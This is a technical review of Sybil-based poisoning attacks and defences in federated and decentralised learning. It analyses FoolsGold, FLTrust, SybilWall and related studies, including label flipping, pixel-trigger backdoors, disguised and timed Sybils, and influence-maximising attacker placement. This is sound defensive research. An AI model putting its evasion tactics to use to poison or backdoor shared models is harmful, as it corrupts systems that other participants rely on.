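
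### Small biases over many rounds

Honest updates vary even when participants have identical data, because each participant usually computes its updates on a random sample of its examples. A Sybil can hide in that noise. Suppose the model is already at its best value, so honest updates scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A Sybil that sends −0.5 every round looks ordinary in any single round, but its updates add up over time while the honest noise cancels out.

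Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this defeats every rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For any such rule there is a training problem on which the expected error stays at least of the order of

$$\frac{\delta \sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious fraction, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the honest noise and $\mu$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. The flatter the loss, the larger the error. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and enough participants for the attackers to number at least a handful, but it needs no heterogeneity and no malicious majority.

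Averaging each participant's updates over many rounds exposes the Sybil in the example. Over 100 rounds, an honest participant's average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the Sybil's steady −0.5 lies five standard deviations from the honest mean. Karimireddy and colleagues combine *momentum*, in which each participant sends a running average of its gradients, with *centred clipping*, which limits how far any update can pull the result from a reference point such as the previous round's result. They prove that the combination converges when the honest data are identically distributed. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presented redesigned attacks that get around centred clipping by using the previous round's result, which the server broadcasts.

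Records help only if an account belongs to the same participant from one round to the next. If the malicious accounts can change every round, the lower bound applies to all algorithms, with or without memory. In Fung and colleagues' classification, churners do this by leaving and rejoining under new names. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest registering all participants in advance, so the proof that history helps depends on someone having already established who the participants are.

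### A minority overall, a majority in one round

All these limits apply to the updates that arrive in a round. In ordinary federated learning the server hears from a subset of participants, and chance can put too many Sybils in it. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, work out how often. If $F$ of $N$ registered participants are Sybils and $k$ participants take part at random, the probability that exactly $i$ of them are Sybils is

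$$P(i) = \binom{F}{i} \binom{N-F}{k-i} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If 30 of 200 participants (15%) are Sybils and four participants take part in each round, Sybils make up at least half of the group in about 11% of rounds. With 40 per round, the chance is below one in a million. If rounds are independent and Sybils make up at least half of the group with probability $P$ in each, the chance that this happens at least once in $W$ rounds is $1 - (1-P)^W$. For groups of four, that is 68% after ten rounds.

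Maric and Abbas simulated the same population with a rule that works when up to a third of participants are malicious. When each participant was available 2% of the time, the Sybils reached that threshold in more than 21% of rounds. Crossing it removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily ruin the model, so they also simulated 300 rounds of training with the median while the attackers sent reversed updates. The squared error fell below 0.001 when 30% of participants were available, but stayed around 0.01 when 3% were. Skipping every round with fewer than eight participants removed the error spikes but slowed training. Saving up updates until eight had arrived also removed the spikes, with little delay.

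Random absence is the mild case, because an attacker can keep Sybils permanently available. If the 30 Sybils are always online and the 170 honest participants are online only 10% of the time, a typical round has 30 Sybils and 17 honest participants. The Sybils then make up 15% of the accounts but send 64% of the updates, and waiting for a larger group would not help. The simulations of skipping and saving do not cover this case, because they give honest and malicious participants the same availability.

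*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that training can be robust even when only some clients participate in each round, if the server clips the differences between successive gradients. Clipping limits the damage one bad round can do.

### What can lift the majority limit

The swap argument works because either group of accounts could equally well be the honest one. A server can exceed the one-half limit only if it has information that distinguishes the honest group from the Sybils.

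A rule may assume something about how Sybils behave, as FoolsGold does in assuming that their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. In the earlier example, which had six identical Sybil values of −1 and five scattered honest values, a server that rejects tight clusters would correctly reject the six Sybil values even though they were the majority. The tie returns if the attacker scatters the Sybils' values in the same way as the honest ones.

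The server can also hold trusted data. Cao and colleagues have the server collect a small clean *root dataset*, perhaps 100 examples that staff label by hand, and compute its own update $g_0$ on it in each round. FLTrust gives participant $i$'s update $g_i$ a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between the two, or zero if the cosine is negative:

$$TS_i = \max\left(0, \; \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert g_0 \rVert} \right)$$

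It then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by the scores:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i \, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \, g_i$$

Suppose the server's own update and those of ten honest participants are all (1, 0). Sybils that send (−1, 0) score zero and have no effect, however many there are. Sybils that send (0.6, 0.8) score 0.6 each, because their updates partly align with the server's. Thirty of them, three quarters of all participants, change the result to about (0.74, 0.51). The model still improves along the first coordinate, at about three quarters of the speed, but it also drifts along the second. More of these Sybils would bring the result closer to (0.6, 0.8) but would never reverse it.

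Cao and colleagues prove that for any number of malicious participants the distance between FLTrust's model and the best one stays bounded, with high probability. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped expected loss, a single training step per participant per round, a suitable learning rate, and honest data and root data drawn independently from the same distribution, which excludes heterogeneous data. The bound also grows with the square root of the ratio of values in the model to root examples, so for a neural network with a million values and 100 root examples the bound is too loose to guarantee much. FLTrust did far better than the bound in their experiments. With 60% of participants malicious and an attack designed against FLTrust, a digit recogniser had a 4% error rate, the same as FedAvg without an attack. Digits are an easy case, though, and FLTrust did much worse in Sun and colleagues'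 CIFAR-10 test.

Admission control keeps the number of attacker accounts below the limit without changing the limit itself. Registration or an identity check makes each additional account hard to get, so a server can justify assuming an honest majority. This requires the central authority that Douceur thought unavoidable, and it doesn't protect against a registered participant who turns malicious. With ten honest hospitals and one such insider, the robustness coefficient is still at least 1/9, and the errors from heterogeneous data and small repeated biases remain.

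## Experiments by the designers of FoolsGold

FoolsGold was designed to get past the majority limit by looking for Sybils that resemble each other. Sybils used to make the model classify 1s as 7s have to keep pushing it in the same direction, whereas honest participants with different data push it in different directions. Unlike the trimmed mean and Krum, FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of attackers. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) first described the rule in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, and Fung and colleagues presented a revised version in 2020 at RAID, a computer security conference.

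FoolsGold also requires the server to see every individual update, which rules out secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum. At least one honest participant must hold examples of each class the model has to recognise, since otherwise the model has no honest data for that class. Fung and colleagues exclude attackers who simply enlarge their updates, arguing that existing rules already catch them.

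### How the rule works

The server first adds up all the updates $\Delta_{i,t}$ that participant $i$ has sent so far:

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

Adding up the updates cancels much of the random variation between rounds, so the Sybils' shared goal stands out.

The server then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of totals:

$$cs_{ij} = \frac{\langle H_i, H_j \rangle}{\lVert H_i \rVert \, \lVert H_j \rVert}$$

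The cosine similarity of two clients' total updates is 1 if the totals point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The totals' lengths don't affect it, so an attacker can't make two Sybils look different by enlarging one Sybil's updates. The server can also restrict the comparison to the features that most affect the model's answers, which it identifies by their large weights in the model's last layer.

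Let $v_i$ be participant $i$'s highest similarity to anyone else. An honest participant may have a high value by bad luck. If Sybils label 1s as 7s, for example, the participant with the genuine 7s may send updates rather like theirs. *Pardoning* reduces the penalty for whichever of the two has the weaker match elsewhere. Whenever $v_j > v_i$, the server replaces

$$cs_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; cs_{ij} \, \frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

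Participant $i$'s weight is one minus its highest remaining similarity, $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij}$. The server divides all the weights by the largest one, so at least one participant always keeps full weight. The last step is a logit function, which pushes weights towards the two extremes:

$$\alpha_i \;\leftarrow\; \kappa \left( \ln \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i} + 0.5 \right)$$

The server turns negative results into 0 and results above 1 into 1. The setting $\kappa$ controls how sharply the weights rise from 0 to 1, and Fung and colleagues used $\kappa = 1$. At that value, any weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and any weight above about 0.62 becomes 1. The server then multiplies each update by its weight, regardless of how many examples the participant declares, and adds the weighted updates to the model.

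Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 0.2 to the only honest participant.

| | Sybil A | Sybil B | Honest participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| After pardoning | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| One minus that | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| After rescaling | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1 |
| After the logit step | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the logit step, each Sybil would keep about 2% of the honest participant's weight, so 48 Sybils together would equal that participant's weight. Fung and colleagues tested this by turning the step off while 990 Sybils attacked ten honest participants. The attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 93%.

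FoolsGold's designers also switched off two other parts of the rule. Without pardoning, an attack on a network-intrusion model still failed, but the model misclassified 99.9% of harmless traffic, up from about 20%, because the rule had penalised the honest participant who held that traffic. Without the update history, five Sybils that trained on partly honest data, one example at a time, reached a 35% success rate, compared with 0.3% when the server kept the history.

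Each part therefore matters against some attack. However, most of the 2020 experiments used neither the history nor the selection of important features, so the results for ordinary Sybils come from a simpler rule than the one that resists the more careful attackers.

### Ten honest participants and up to nine Sybils

The basic experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten honest participants who each held all the examples of one digit. The model was a softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers and one weight for each combination of pixel and digit, 7,840 in all.

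Fung and colleagues first showed that two Sybils are enough to poison this model under plain averaging. One Sybil with 1s labelled as 7s had a success rate of 36%, and two had 96%. Accuracy on the other nine digits barely changed, falling from 90.2% without an attack to 88.8% with two Sybils. Two Sybils made up only 17% of the twelve participants, but they outnumbered the one honest participant training the model on correctly labelled 1s.

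In 2020, Fung and colleagues ran the same setup with zero to nine Sybils and compared FoolsGold with plain averaging, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, set to 10% and 20%. In the label-flipping attack, all the Sybils held the same 1s labelled as 7s. In the backdoor attack, each held a random sample of all the digits, with every image labelled 7 and marked with a white pixel in the bottom-right corner. FoolsGold withstood both attacks even with nine Sybils, while each of the other rules failed as the number of Sybils grew.

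Multi-Krum did especially badly, although Fung and colleagues gave it the true number of Sybils. In this setup, it keeps the updates that are closest to their eight nearest neighbours. Honest updates are far apart because the participants hold different digits. With nine Sybils, all eight of a Sybil's nearest neighbours can be other Sybils. Multi-Krum therefore keeps the Sybils' updates and discards honest ones, which removes a whole digit from training for each honest update discarded.

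The median failed even though the nine Sybils were a minority of the 19 participants, probably because of how the data was divided. Nine of the ten honest participants have no 1s, which makes the one who has them an outlier on exactly the weights that separate 1s from 7s.

Giving each participant a single digit therefore favours FoolsGold. It makes honest updates as different from one another as possible, which helps a rule based on similarity, and it is close to the worst case for a rule based on consensus, such as Multi-Krum. In their 2018 paper, Fung and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum on evenly mixed digits, the setting it was designed for. It still failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the participants, but in that test it was configured for two attackers regardless of the actual number.

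The 2018 paper also tested Reject on Negative Influence (RONI), a rule that applies each update to the model and rejects it if accuracy on a trusted validation set falls. The server had 10,000 validation images covering all ten digits. Of ten honest participants and five Sybils, only the honest participant who held the 1s got a positive score. An honest update trained only on 4s makes the model worse at all the other digits, so RONI rejects it along with the Sybils' updates.

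### One attacker does more damage than 990

The 2020 experiments added three datasets. VGGFace2 contains photographs of faces, and Fung and colleagues used the ten people with the most pictures. KDDCup contains records of network traffic in 23 classes, and the Amazon dataset contains 1,500 product reviews in 50 classes. Each class again had one honest owner. Fung and colleagues gave these figures for FoolsGold in their conference slides:

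| Dataset and attack | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 92% | – |
| MNIST, one attacker | 74% | 23% |
| MNIST, five Sybils | 91% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 990 Sybils | 91% | 0.1% |
| VGGFace2, no attack | 78% | – |
| VGGFace2, one attacker | 62% | 44% |
| VGGFace2, five Sybils | 78% | 0.1% |

When all participants were honest, FoolsGold lost no accuracy compared with plain averaging, which reached 91% on MNIST and 75% on VGGFace2. It also kept its accuracy when 99% of the participants were Sybils. A Sybil's weight depends only on its closest match, so once every Sybil closely resembles another, adding hundreds more has no further effect. This is compatible with the majority limit, because these Sybils did not try to imitate unrelated honest participants.

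The choice of digits made little difference either. Fung and colleagues had five Sybils try every pair of a true digit and a false label, and the highest success rate was 2%.

A single attacker's closest match is an honest participant, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Suppose that an attacker who labels 1s as 7s has a similarity of 0.7 to the honest participant who holds the 7s, and that no other two participants are similar. The attacker and the honest participant have the same highest similarity, so pardoning changes neither weight, and both end with a weight of 0. The attack fails, but the model no longer learns 7s. If their similarity were 0.3 instead, both would keep full weight and the attack would succeed, as it does under plain averaging.

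A second Sybil makes the problem easier. If it has a similarity of 0.98 to the first Sybil and 0.7 to the honest participant who holds the 7s, pardoning reduces the honest participant's similarity from 0.7 to 0.5. The honest participant then gets half its weight back, and both Sybils get a weight of 0.

The published results contain both kinds of failure. With one backdoor attacker, the attack success rate was 0, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model rarely recognised a 7. With one attacker on KDDCup, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest participant for colluding with the attacker. In the MNIST run in the table, the attack made the model misclassify 23% of the targeted images, and overall accuracy fell to 74%. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded on 36% of the targeted images, but overall accuracy in the 2018 experiment works out at about 86%, so FoolsGold reduced overall accuracy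 more than the attack did.

FoolsGold's worst-case accuracy on MNIST is therefore 74%, which occurs against the weakest attacker in the table. Testing only with five or more Sybils would have given a worst case of 91%.

### Adding Multi-Krum

Robust statistical rules work best against a lone attacker, so Fung and colleagues combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum set to expect one attacker. They tested the combination on MNIST with five Sybils flipping labels while a separate attacker sent updates that pointed straight at its own goal.

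| Rule | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.8% | 98.2% |
| Both | 91.6% | 0.2% |

FoolsGold alone stopped the Sybils but not the lone attacker, who reduced accuracy. Multi-Krum alone could remove only one of the six malicious participants. Using both restored accuracy to the level of a run without an attack.

This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone seeking a consistent defence, but it covers only one combination of attackers. There was exactly one lone attacker, and Multi-Krum was set to expect one. If there had been none, Multi-Krum would still have removed an update in every round, which can keep the model from learning a digit when each participant holds data for only one. If there had been two lone attackers with different goals, Multi-Krum would have left one in. The combined rule also gives up some of FoolsGold's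 main advantage, since the server must again guess the number of attackers, though only those who don't resemble one another.

### When honest participants have similar data

FoolsGold should run into trouble when some honest participants resemble one another and others are distinctive. In an example with three honest hospitals and no attacker, two treat similar patients and have a similarity of 0.7, while the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each. FoolsGold's formula gives the first two a weight of 0, so the model learns only from the third. If all three had a similarity of 0.7 to one another, they would start with the same low weight and the rescaling would raise it to 1, so none would lose influence.

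Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with ten honest participants and five Sybils that labelled 0s as 1s. They varied the honest participants' data over five levels, from a single class each to a uniform sample of all classes. They varied the Sybils' data over the same five levels, from only poisoned examples to a sample in which 10% were poisoned. They tested all 25 combinations on both MNIST and VGGFace2. They report that the attack success rate stayed below 1% throughout, although their VGGFace2 results include one rate of 1.2%. Even when the honest participants had uniform samples, random batches made their updates differ from one another, while the shared false label made the Sybils' updates similar.

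These figures are success rates, so they don't show whether honest participants were given less weight. The 2018 version of the test also measured accuracy, and it included the Amazon reviews and KDDCup, which the 2020 grid omits. Fung and colleagues found that accuracy fell on all three datasets as the honest participants' classes overlapped more. Accuracy stayed fairly high on MNIST and Amazon, and was remarkably good when everyone had every class. Results on KDDCup were erratic. The attack often succeeded at overlaps of 60% and 80%, and accuracy was very poor at complete overlap. Fung and colleagues attribute this to KDDCup having only 41 features, compared with 784 for MNIST and 10,000 for Amazon, which makes honest updates from the same class nearly alike.

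In a later review, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that rules like FoolsGold penalise legitimate updates that happen to be similar, which significantly reduces performance.

### Sybils that know the rule

An attacker who knows how FoolsGold works will try to make the Sybils look less alike. In the 2018 tests, Sybils diluted their poisoned examples with correctly labelled ones, in proportions from 20% to 80%, and the attack's success rate never averaged more than 0.3%. Smaller training batches make updates noisier, but batches of a single example raised the success rate only on the Amazon reviews, where it reached 4.8%.

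Sybils did better when they added perturbations to their updates that cancel in the sum. On MNIST, they succeeded when the server compared all the model's features. Much of a digit image is black background, so a Sybil can alter many weights without affecting the model or the attack. When the server compared only the most important features, less than a tenth of the total, the attack's success rate fell to nearly 0.

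When FoolsGold compared only 1% of the features, accuracy began to drop because honest participants also looked alike. Weighting every feature by its importance worked about as well as the best cut-off and removed the need to choose one. For deep networks, Fung and colleagues compared participants' updates only in the last layer and left the other layers to future work, because it is much harder to tell which weights matter in those layers. In 2026, Tertulino and colleagues left out the feature weighting and found that FoolsGold stopped similar Sybils but not disguised ones.

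FoolsGold had more difficulty countering an attack in which Sybils monitor the similarity of their own histories and send poisoned updates only while it is low. It caught Sybils that tolerated a similarity above 0.27. Sybils with a lower limit escaped detection but poisoned the model less often, so the attacker needed more of them to have the same influence. Fung and colleagues estimated that, at a limit of 0.01, the attacker would need at least ten Sybils for each honest participant who held the targeted class. Under plain averaging, slightly more than one is enough.

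The estimate is scaled up from a run with two Sybils, based on how often they could send poison. Ten Sybils have 45 pairs to keep dissimilar instead of one, so the true number might be higher. The attacker also doesn't know how many honest participants hold the class. Still, a tenfold increase is not much protection where accounts are free, and Fung and colleagues say in their slides that enough coordinated attackers can defeat the rule. In the main experiments, 990 Sybils did no more damage than five, but with timed poisoning every extra Sybil helps the attacker.

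### The range of attacks and models

Fung and colleagues present FoolsGold as a defence against Sybils that share a dataset, stay in the system and are used to cause specific errors, a narrower claim than its result against 990 Sybils might suggest. In their conclusion, they list coordinated attacks, including the disguised and timed ones, among the strategies that it does not handle well.

The same paper introduces an untargeted attack called *training inflation*, in which Sybils disrupt the signals that a server uses to decide when training is finished. Five Sybils among 15 participants could prolong training indefinitely, both under plain averaging and under Multi-Krum set to expect two attackers. The experiment does not include FoolsGold, which the paper tests only against targeted poisoning. The paper's convergence proof is also limited to targeted poisoning. It assumes that all Sybils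 share one ideal update and that honest participants' ideal updates differ enough to keep full weight. Under these assumptions, training proceeds as if only the honest participants were there.

There is good evidence that FoolsGold performs consistently against cloned Sybils making targeted attacks. It withstood label flipping and backdoors at Sybil shares from roughly a third to 99%, without any change to its settings. Other tests changed the rule itself, running it without history or feature selection against ordinary Sybils, with feature selection against disguised ones, and with Multi-Krum against a lone attacker. The published experiments do not test one complete version against all of these attacks.

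The models were also small, even for 2020. The experiments on three of the four datasets used the softmax classifier. The two networks for VGGFace2, both pretrained on a large image collection, had 727,000 and 128 million parameters. The open-enrolment language model of 2025 was about nine times the size of the larger network.

The number of participants also limits FoolsGold. Each run of the algorithm took less than 1.5 seconds with 50 participants, but Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. It rises from 1,225 with 50 participants to 499,500 with 1,000. The server also has to store a model-sized history for each participant.

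## Experiments by the designers of SybilWall, on networks without a server

FoolsGold compares the updates of all participants with one another, but on a network without a server each participant receives updates only from its neighbours. An attacker can link each Sybil to a different group of honest participants, so that none of them receives two Sybil updates at once. To each honest participant, the attack then looks like the work of a lone attacker, the case FoolsGold handles worst.

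Werthenbach and Pouwelse designed SybilWall to close this gap, in Werthenbach's July 2023 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. They first ran FoolsGold with and without a server. When they used a server to train LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, FoolsGold resisted Sybils much better than FedAvg. Without a server, FoolsGold's protection depended heavily on how the nodes were connected.

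### Comparing Sybils that have different neighbours

In SybilWall, every participant runs a modified version of FoolsGold. It works on histories, as the original does, but participant $i$'s history is the sum of its complete trained models $w_i^t$, not of the changes it made to them:

$$h_i^T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} w_i^t$$

In each round, a participant sends every neighbour its own digitally signed history and that of one other participant. The receiver subtracts the neighbour's previous history from the latest one to recover the neighbour's current model. It then applies FoolsGold's similarity scores to all the histories it has stored, including those of participants it has no link to, and uses the resulting weights to average its direct neighbours' models. It leaves its own model out of the comparison and gives it full weight in the average, because Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that an attacker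 cannot interfere with training on someone else's machine.

Suppose A and B are honest neighbours, one Sybil is linked only to A, and a second Sybil is linked only to B. At first, A has the first Sybil's history but no other history that resembles it. When B passes on the second Sybil's history, A finds that the two are nearly identical and cuts the weight of its Sybil neighbour to almost nothing. B can do the same once A passes on the first Sybil's history.

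Participants choose at random which history to pass on. A history that has travelled $d$ links gets the weight

$$P(d) = \lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

In the experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.8, so each extra link reduces the weight to 45% of its previous value and the histories of nearby participants circulate most. The signatures stop a Sybil from altering honest histories in transit. Without them, a Sybil could make two honest participants look alike, causing the similarity check to penalise them.

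SybilWall uses complete models rather than the changes made in training because a participant cannot see which models its neighbours started from. A server sends everybody the same starting model, but on a network without one, each participant starts from its own mixture of its neighbours' models, and a Sybil could lie about that mixture. If the poisoned model is the single number 5, one Sybil could claim to have started from 3 and another from 9, and their changes would appear to be +2 and −4 although both sent the same model. Werthenbach and Pouwelse concede that changes would reflect a participant's data better, because a complete model also contains what the participant absorbed from its neighbours.

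### Attack edge density

On a network, the number of Sybils says little about the strength of an attack, because a Sybil can only influence honest participants through its links. Werthenbach and Pouwelse therefore measure an attack by its *attack edge density* $\phi$, the average number of links to Sybils per honest participant. They distinguish three scenarios:

- In a *dense* attack, $\phi$ is at least 2 and every honest participant has at least two Sybils as neighbours. Each can detect the resemblance without any outside information.
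- In a *distributed* attack, $\phi$ is below 2 but not very small. Some honest participants have only one Sybil neighbour and need other people's histories to detect it.
- In a *sparse* attack, $\phi$ is so small that most honest participants have no Sybil neighbour. SybilWall has no specific defence against this and relies on the poison fading as honest participants repeatedly average and retrain their models.

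The simulated attacker spreads the links as evenly as possible. At a density of 1.5 with 99 honest participants, there are 149 links, so each participant gets one and 50 get a second. A clustering algorithm chooses those 50 so that they are far apart but every honest participant is close to one of them. This is meant to reach the whole network while keeping the Sybils' histories away from one another.

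The experiments allow at most eight links per participant. With 99 honest participants, a density of 1 therefore requires at least 13 Sybils, or 12% of all participants, and a density of 4 requires at least 50, or 34%. Sybils can make up a larger share of one participant's neighbours.

### The comparison on FashionMNIST

The main experiment compares SybilWall with FedAvg, FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median. The participants trained a softmax classifier on Fashion-MNIST, with each class split very unevenly among them. The network was a random geometric graph, which places participants at random points on a plane and links those that are close together. The attacker either swapped the labels of two classes (label flipping) or planted a backdoor, at densities of 1 and 4. Accuracy and attack success are averaged over the models of all honest participants.

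At density 1, SybilWall was the most accurate rule under label flipping and among the most accurate under the backdoor attack. It blocked label flipping, as did some other rules. It resisted the backdoor well at first, but the attack success rate rose steadily during training.

At density 4, most of the rules failed, but FoolsGold and SybilWall appeared unaffected by either attack. Several of the failing rules were more accurate under the backdoor attack than under label flipping, but the backdoor still succeeded. Krum and Multi-Krum even had higher accuracy under the backdoor attack at density 4 than at density 1, a result Werthenbach and Pouwelse call surprising.

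The body of the thesis describes SybilWall as "the only algorithm to consistently score among the best", though it did not score best in every scenario. This is a narrower finding than the abstract's claim that only SybilWall obtained consistent accuracy. FoolsGold performed well at density 4, so it must have done worse at density 1, where each honest participant has a single Sybil neighbour. The median did well at density 1 but not at density 4. SybilWall did well at both because it has FoolsGold's similarity check and a supply of histories to apply it to.

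This is an advantage over FoolsGold on a network. But the comparison covers only four scenarios (two tactics at two densities), on one dataset with one small model. Werthenbach and Pouwelse also don't say how close to the top a rule must be to count as "among the best". They mention no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, so each curve may come from a single run. Repeating the experiments might not change the failures at density 4, but it could easily reorder rules whose curves lie close together.

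### Fewer Sybils did more harm

In a separate test on MNIST, Werthenbach and Pouwelse varied the density from 0.1 to 2. Accuracy barely changed, but both label flipping and the backdoor succeeded more often as the density fell. They take this as evidence that SybilWall removes the incentive to create more Sybils. The result also means an attacker does best by creating very few Sybils.

A density of 0.1 gives the attacker ten links, which two Sybils can supply. About nine in ten honest participants then have no Sybil neighbour, yet attack success averaged over all honest participants was higher than at density 2, when each had two Sybil neighbours. If poison faded quickly with distance, as the design assumes for sparse attacks, the average should have been low. It was probably high because two Sybils far apart on the network seldom have their histories compared, so their honest neighbours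 give them too much weight in every round.

The sweep included only SybilWall. The comparison with other rules started at density 1, so it omitted the sparse attacks that harmed SybilWall most. A rule that limits outliers could well have done better against those attacks. Werthenbach and Pouwelse say that SybilWall cannot stop a lone attacker and would need another defence alongside it.

Label flipping became less successful during training as histories spread through the network and exposed more Sybils, but backdoor attacks became more successful on all four datasets tested, which also included CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Honest participants who have correctly labelled examples of the two swapped classes undo some of the damage from label flipping whenever they train. No honest participant has correctly labelled images containing the attacker's pattern, so ordinary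 training does little to remove a backdoor.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest ending training once accuracy stops improving, before the backdoor becomes effective. This would help in a run with a natural end, but it gives the attacker a reason to prolong the run, as in the training inflation attack that Fung and colleagues described. Stopping early also doesn't help with a model that people keep updating for years.

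On CIFAR-10, label flipping succeeded more often when the honest participants' data were more heterogeneous, probably because fewer of them held examples of the swapped classes. The backdoor attack's success showed no clear trend with heterogeneity. LeNet-5, the larger of the two models, was generally more vulnerable to label flipping than the softmax classifier. Werthenbach and Pouwelse think that having more weights allows Sybil histories to differ more, especially when a participant compares histories from different rounds. If so, current models may be more vulnerable still, since most are much larger than LeNet-5.

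### Adding a median or Krum step

To counter the backdoor, Werthenbach and Pouwelse tried three additions to SybilWall on the house-number photographs. In the first, each participant takes the median of the half of the models that SybilWall scores highest. In the second, it takes a median weighted by those scores. The third uses Krum to exclude one model.

All three reduced attack success, but plain SybilWall had the highest accuracy overall. The weighted median stopped attacks best but lost considerably more accuracy than the others. The Krum step lost little accuracy and added the least protection. The median of the top half protected almost as well as the weighted median and lost less accuracy, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse consider it the most promising.

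The Krum step is odd as they describe it, because it removes the model with the *lowest* Krum score, which is the most central model and the one Krum would normally keep. Fung and colleagues had combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum to remove the most unusual update. If the description is accurate, the test provides little evidence about that combination.

The full comparison did not include any of the three additions. The version of SybilWall that scored consistently is therefore not the one that protects best against backdoors, and it is unknown whether the better-protected version would still be among the most accurate at densities 1 and 4.

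### Sybils that do not look alike

SybilWall depends on the Sybils sending similar models. Sharing data is not enough to make complete models similar, because Sybils in different parts of the network would normally start each round from different mixtures of models. Werthenbach and Pouwelse therefore assume that creating Sybils gives the attacker no extra computing power, so all the Sybils must share one trained model.

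This assumption is weakest for the models in their main comparison. A softmax classifier for Fashion-MNIST has fewer than 8,000 weights, and an attacker could train 50 of them on one ordinary computer. The thesis gives click farms, businesses with large numbers of devices, as an example of attackers who would break the assumption. An attacker can also do so without extra computing power, because a Sybil can take the shared model and add random noise to weights that hardly affect its answers. FoolsGold partly counters such noise by selecting important features, but Werthenbach and Pouwelse leave the equivalent for SybilWall to future work.

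They also assume that every participant has at least one honest neighbour, and exclude attacks that surround a participant with Sybils. Their attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to anyone, so only the evenly spread strategy used in the simulation prevents such attacks.

In *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie tested SybilWall against both identical Sybils and Sybils that generated independent models. They trained a text model to detect spam messages, with 33 malicious participants out of 100. With each kind of Sybil, the attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates or sent random numbers. The researchers scored the model by F1, which combines the share of spam it catches with the share of its spam warnings that are correct.

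They concluded that SybilWall "cannot effectively counter poisoning". No defence in the test stopped label flipping by independent Sybils, which brought F1 close to zero. This contradicts a broad reading of the 2023 claim, but the test did not repeat the 2023 experiment. SybilWall's designers considered only targeted tactics, whereas two of the three tactics here were untargeted. The third, label flipping, was in effect untargeted too, because a spam filter has only two labels.

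SyDeLP, the researchers' own protocol, performed best in that test. It makes participants solve a computational puzzle before each contribution and gives easier puzzles to those with a good record. But the experiment fixed the number of attackers and left out the blockchain on which the protocol runs, so it mostly measured the other half of the design, Multi-Krum, which was set to expect 40 attackers and applied to all 100 models together. Because 67 participants were honest, Multi-Krum could average 60 models without including any from a Sybil.

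In the 2023 experiments, SybilWall withstood attacks that defeated Multi-Krum at density 4, where Sybils made up about a third of the participants or more. Mosqueda González and colleagues found that Multi-Krum did better than SybilWall at almost the same share of Sybils. The two studies differed in the task, the attack tactics and the number of models Multi-Krum received, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. Mosqueda González also describes an extended version of the study, with a second dataset and a fourth kind of attack, in which SyDeLP again performs best.

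### Where the attackers sit

Werthenbach and Pouwelse expected spread-out attack edges to be close to the worst case. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested several ways of choosing which participants to compromise, including one that spreads the attackers out and one of their own that maximises their total influence. They measure influence by

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{b \in B} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ib}$$

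where $H$ is the set of honest participants, $B$ the set of attackers, $T$ the number of rounds and $W$ the table of weights that participants give one another. The entry $(W^t)_{ib}$ is the weight with which attacker $b$'s model reaches participant $i$ after $t$ steps. An attacker can calculate the whole sum from a map of the network, without training anything.

On a random geometric graph, the type of network used for SybilWall, five attackers among 50 participants achieved a mean backdoor success rate of 32% from random positions, 36% from spread-out positions and 49% from positions chosen for influence. The participants used weighted averaging with no defence, so the figures don't transfer directly to SybilWall. Spreading out also helps Sybils avoid comparison, a benefit that $\Phi_T$ does not measure. Still, the result makes it doubtful that SybilWall has been tested in its worst case.

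The attackers' position mattered just as much for a rule with a defence. In BALANCE, a participant accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to its own, and the permitted distance shrinks during training. Gabrielli and Tolomei reran BALANCE with four attackers among 20 participants, placing the attackers first in the positions its designers had used and then in the most influential ones, with the same tactic each time. Backdoor success rose from 16% to 82% on a ring and from 39% to almost 100% on a random network.

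The shape of the network can also change which rule is best. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, gave ten participants one digit each and had one of them reverse its labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. A weighted mean and five robust rules all performed well on one network, but on another the robust rules did much worse and were less accurate than the weighted mean.

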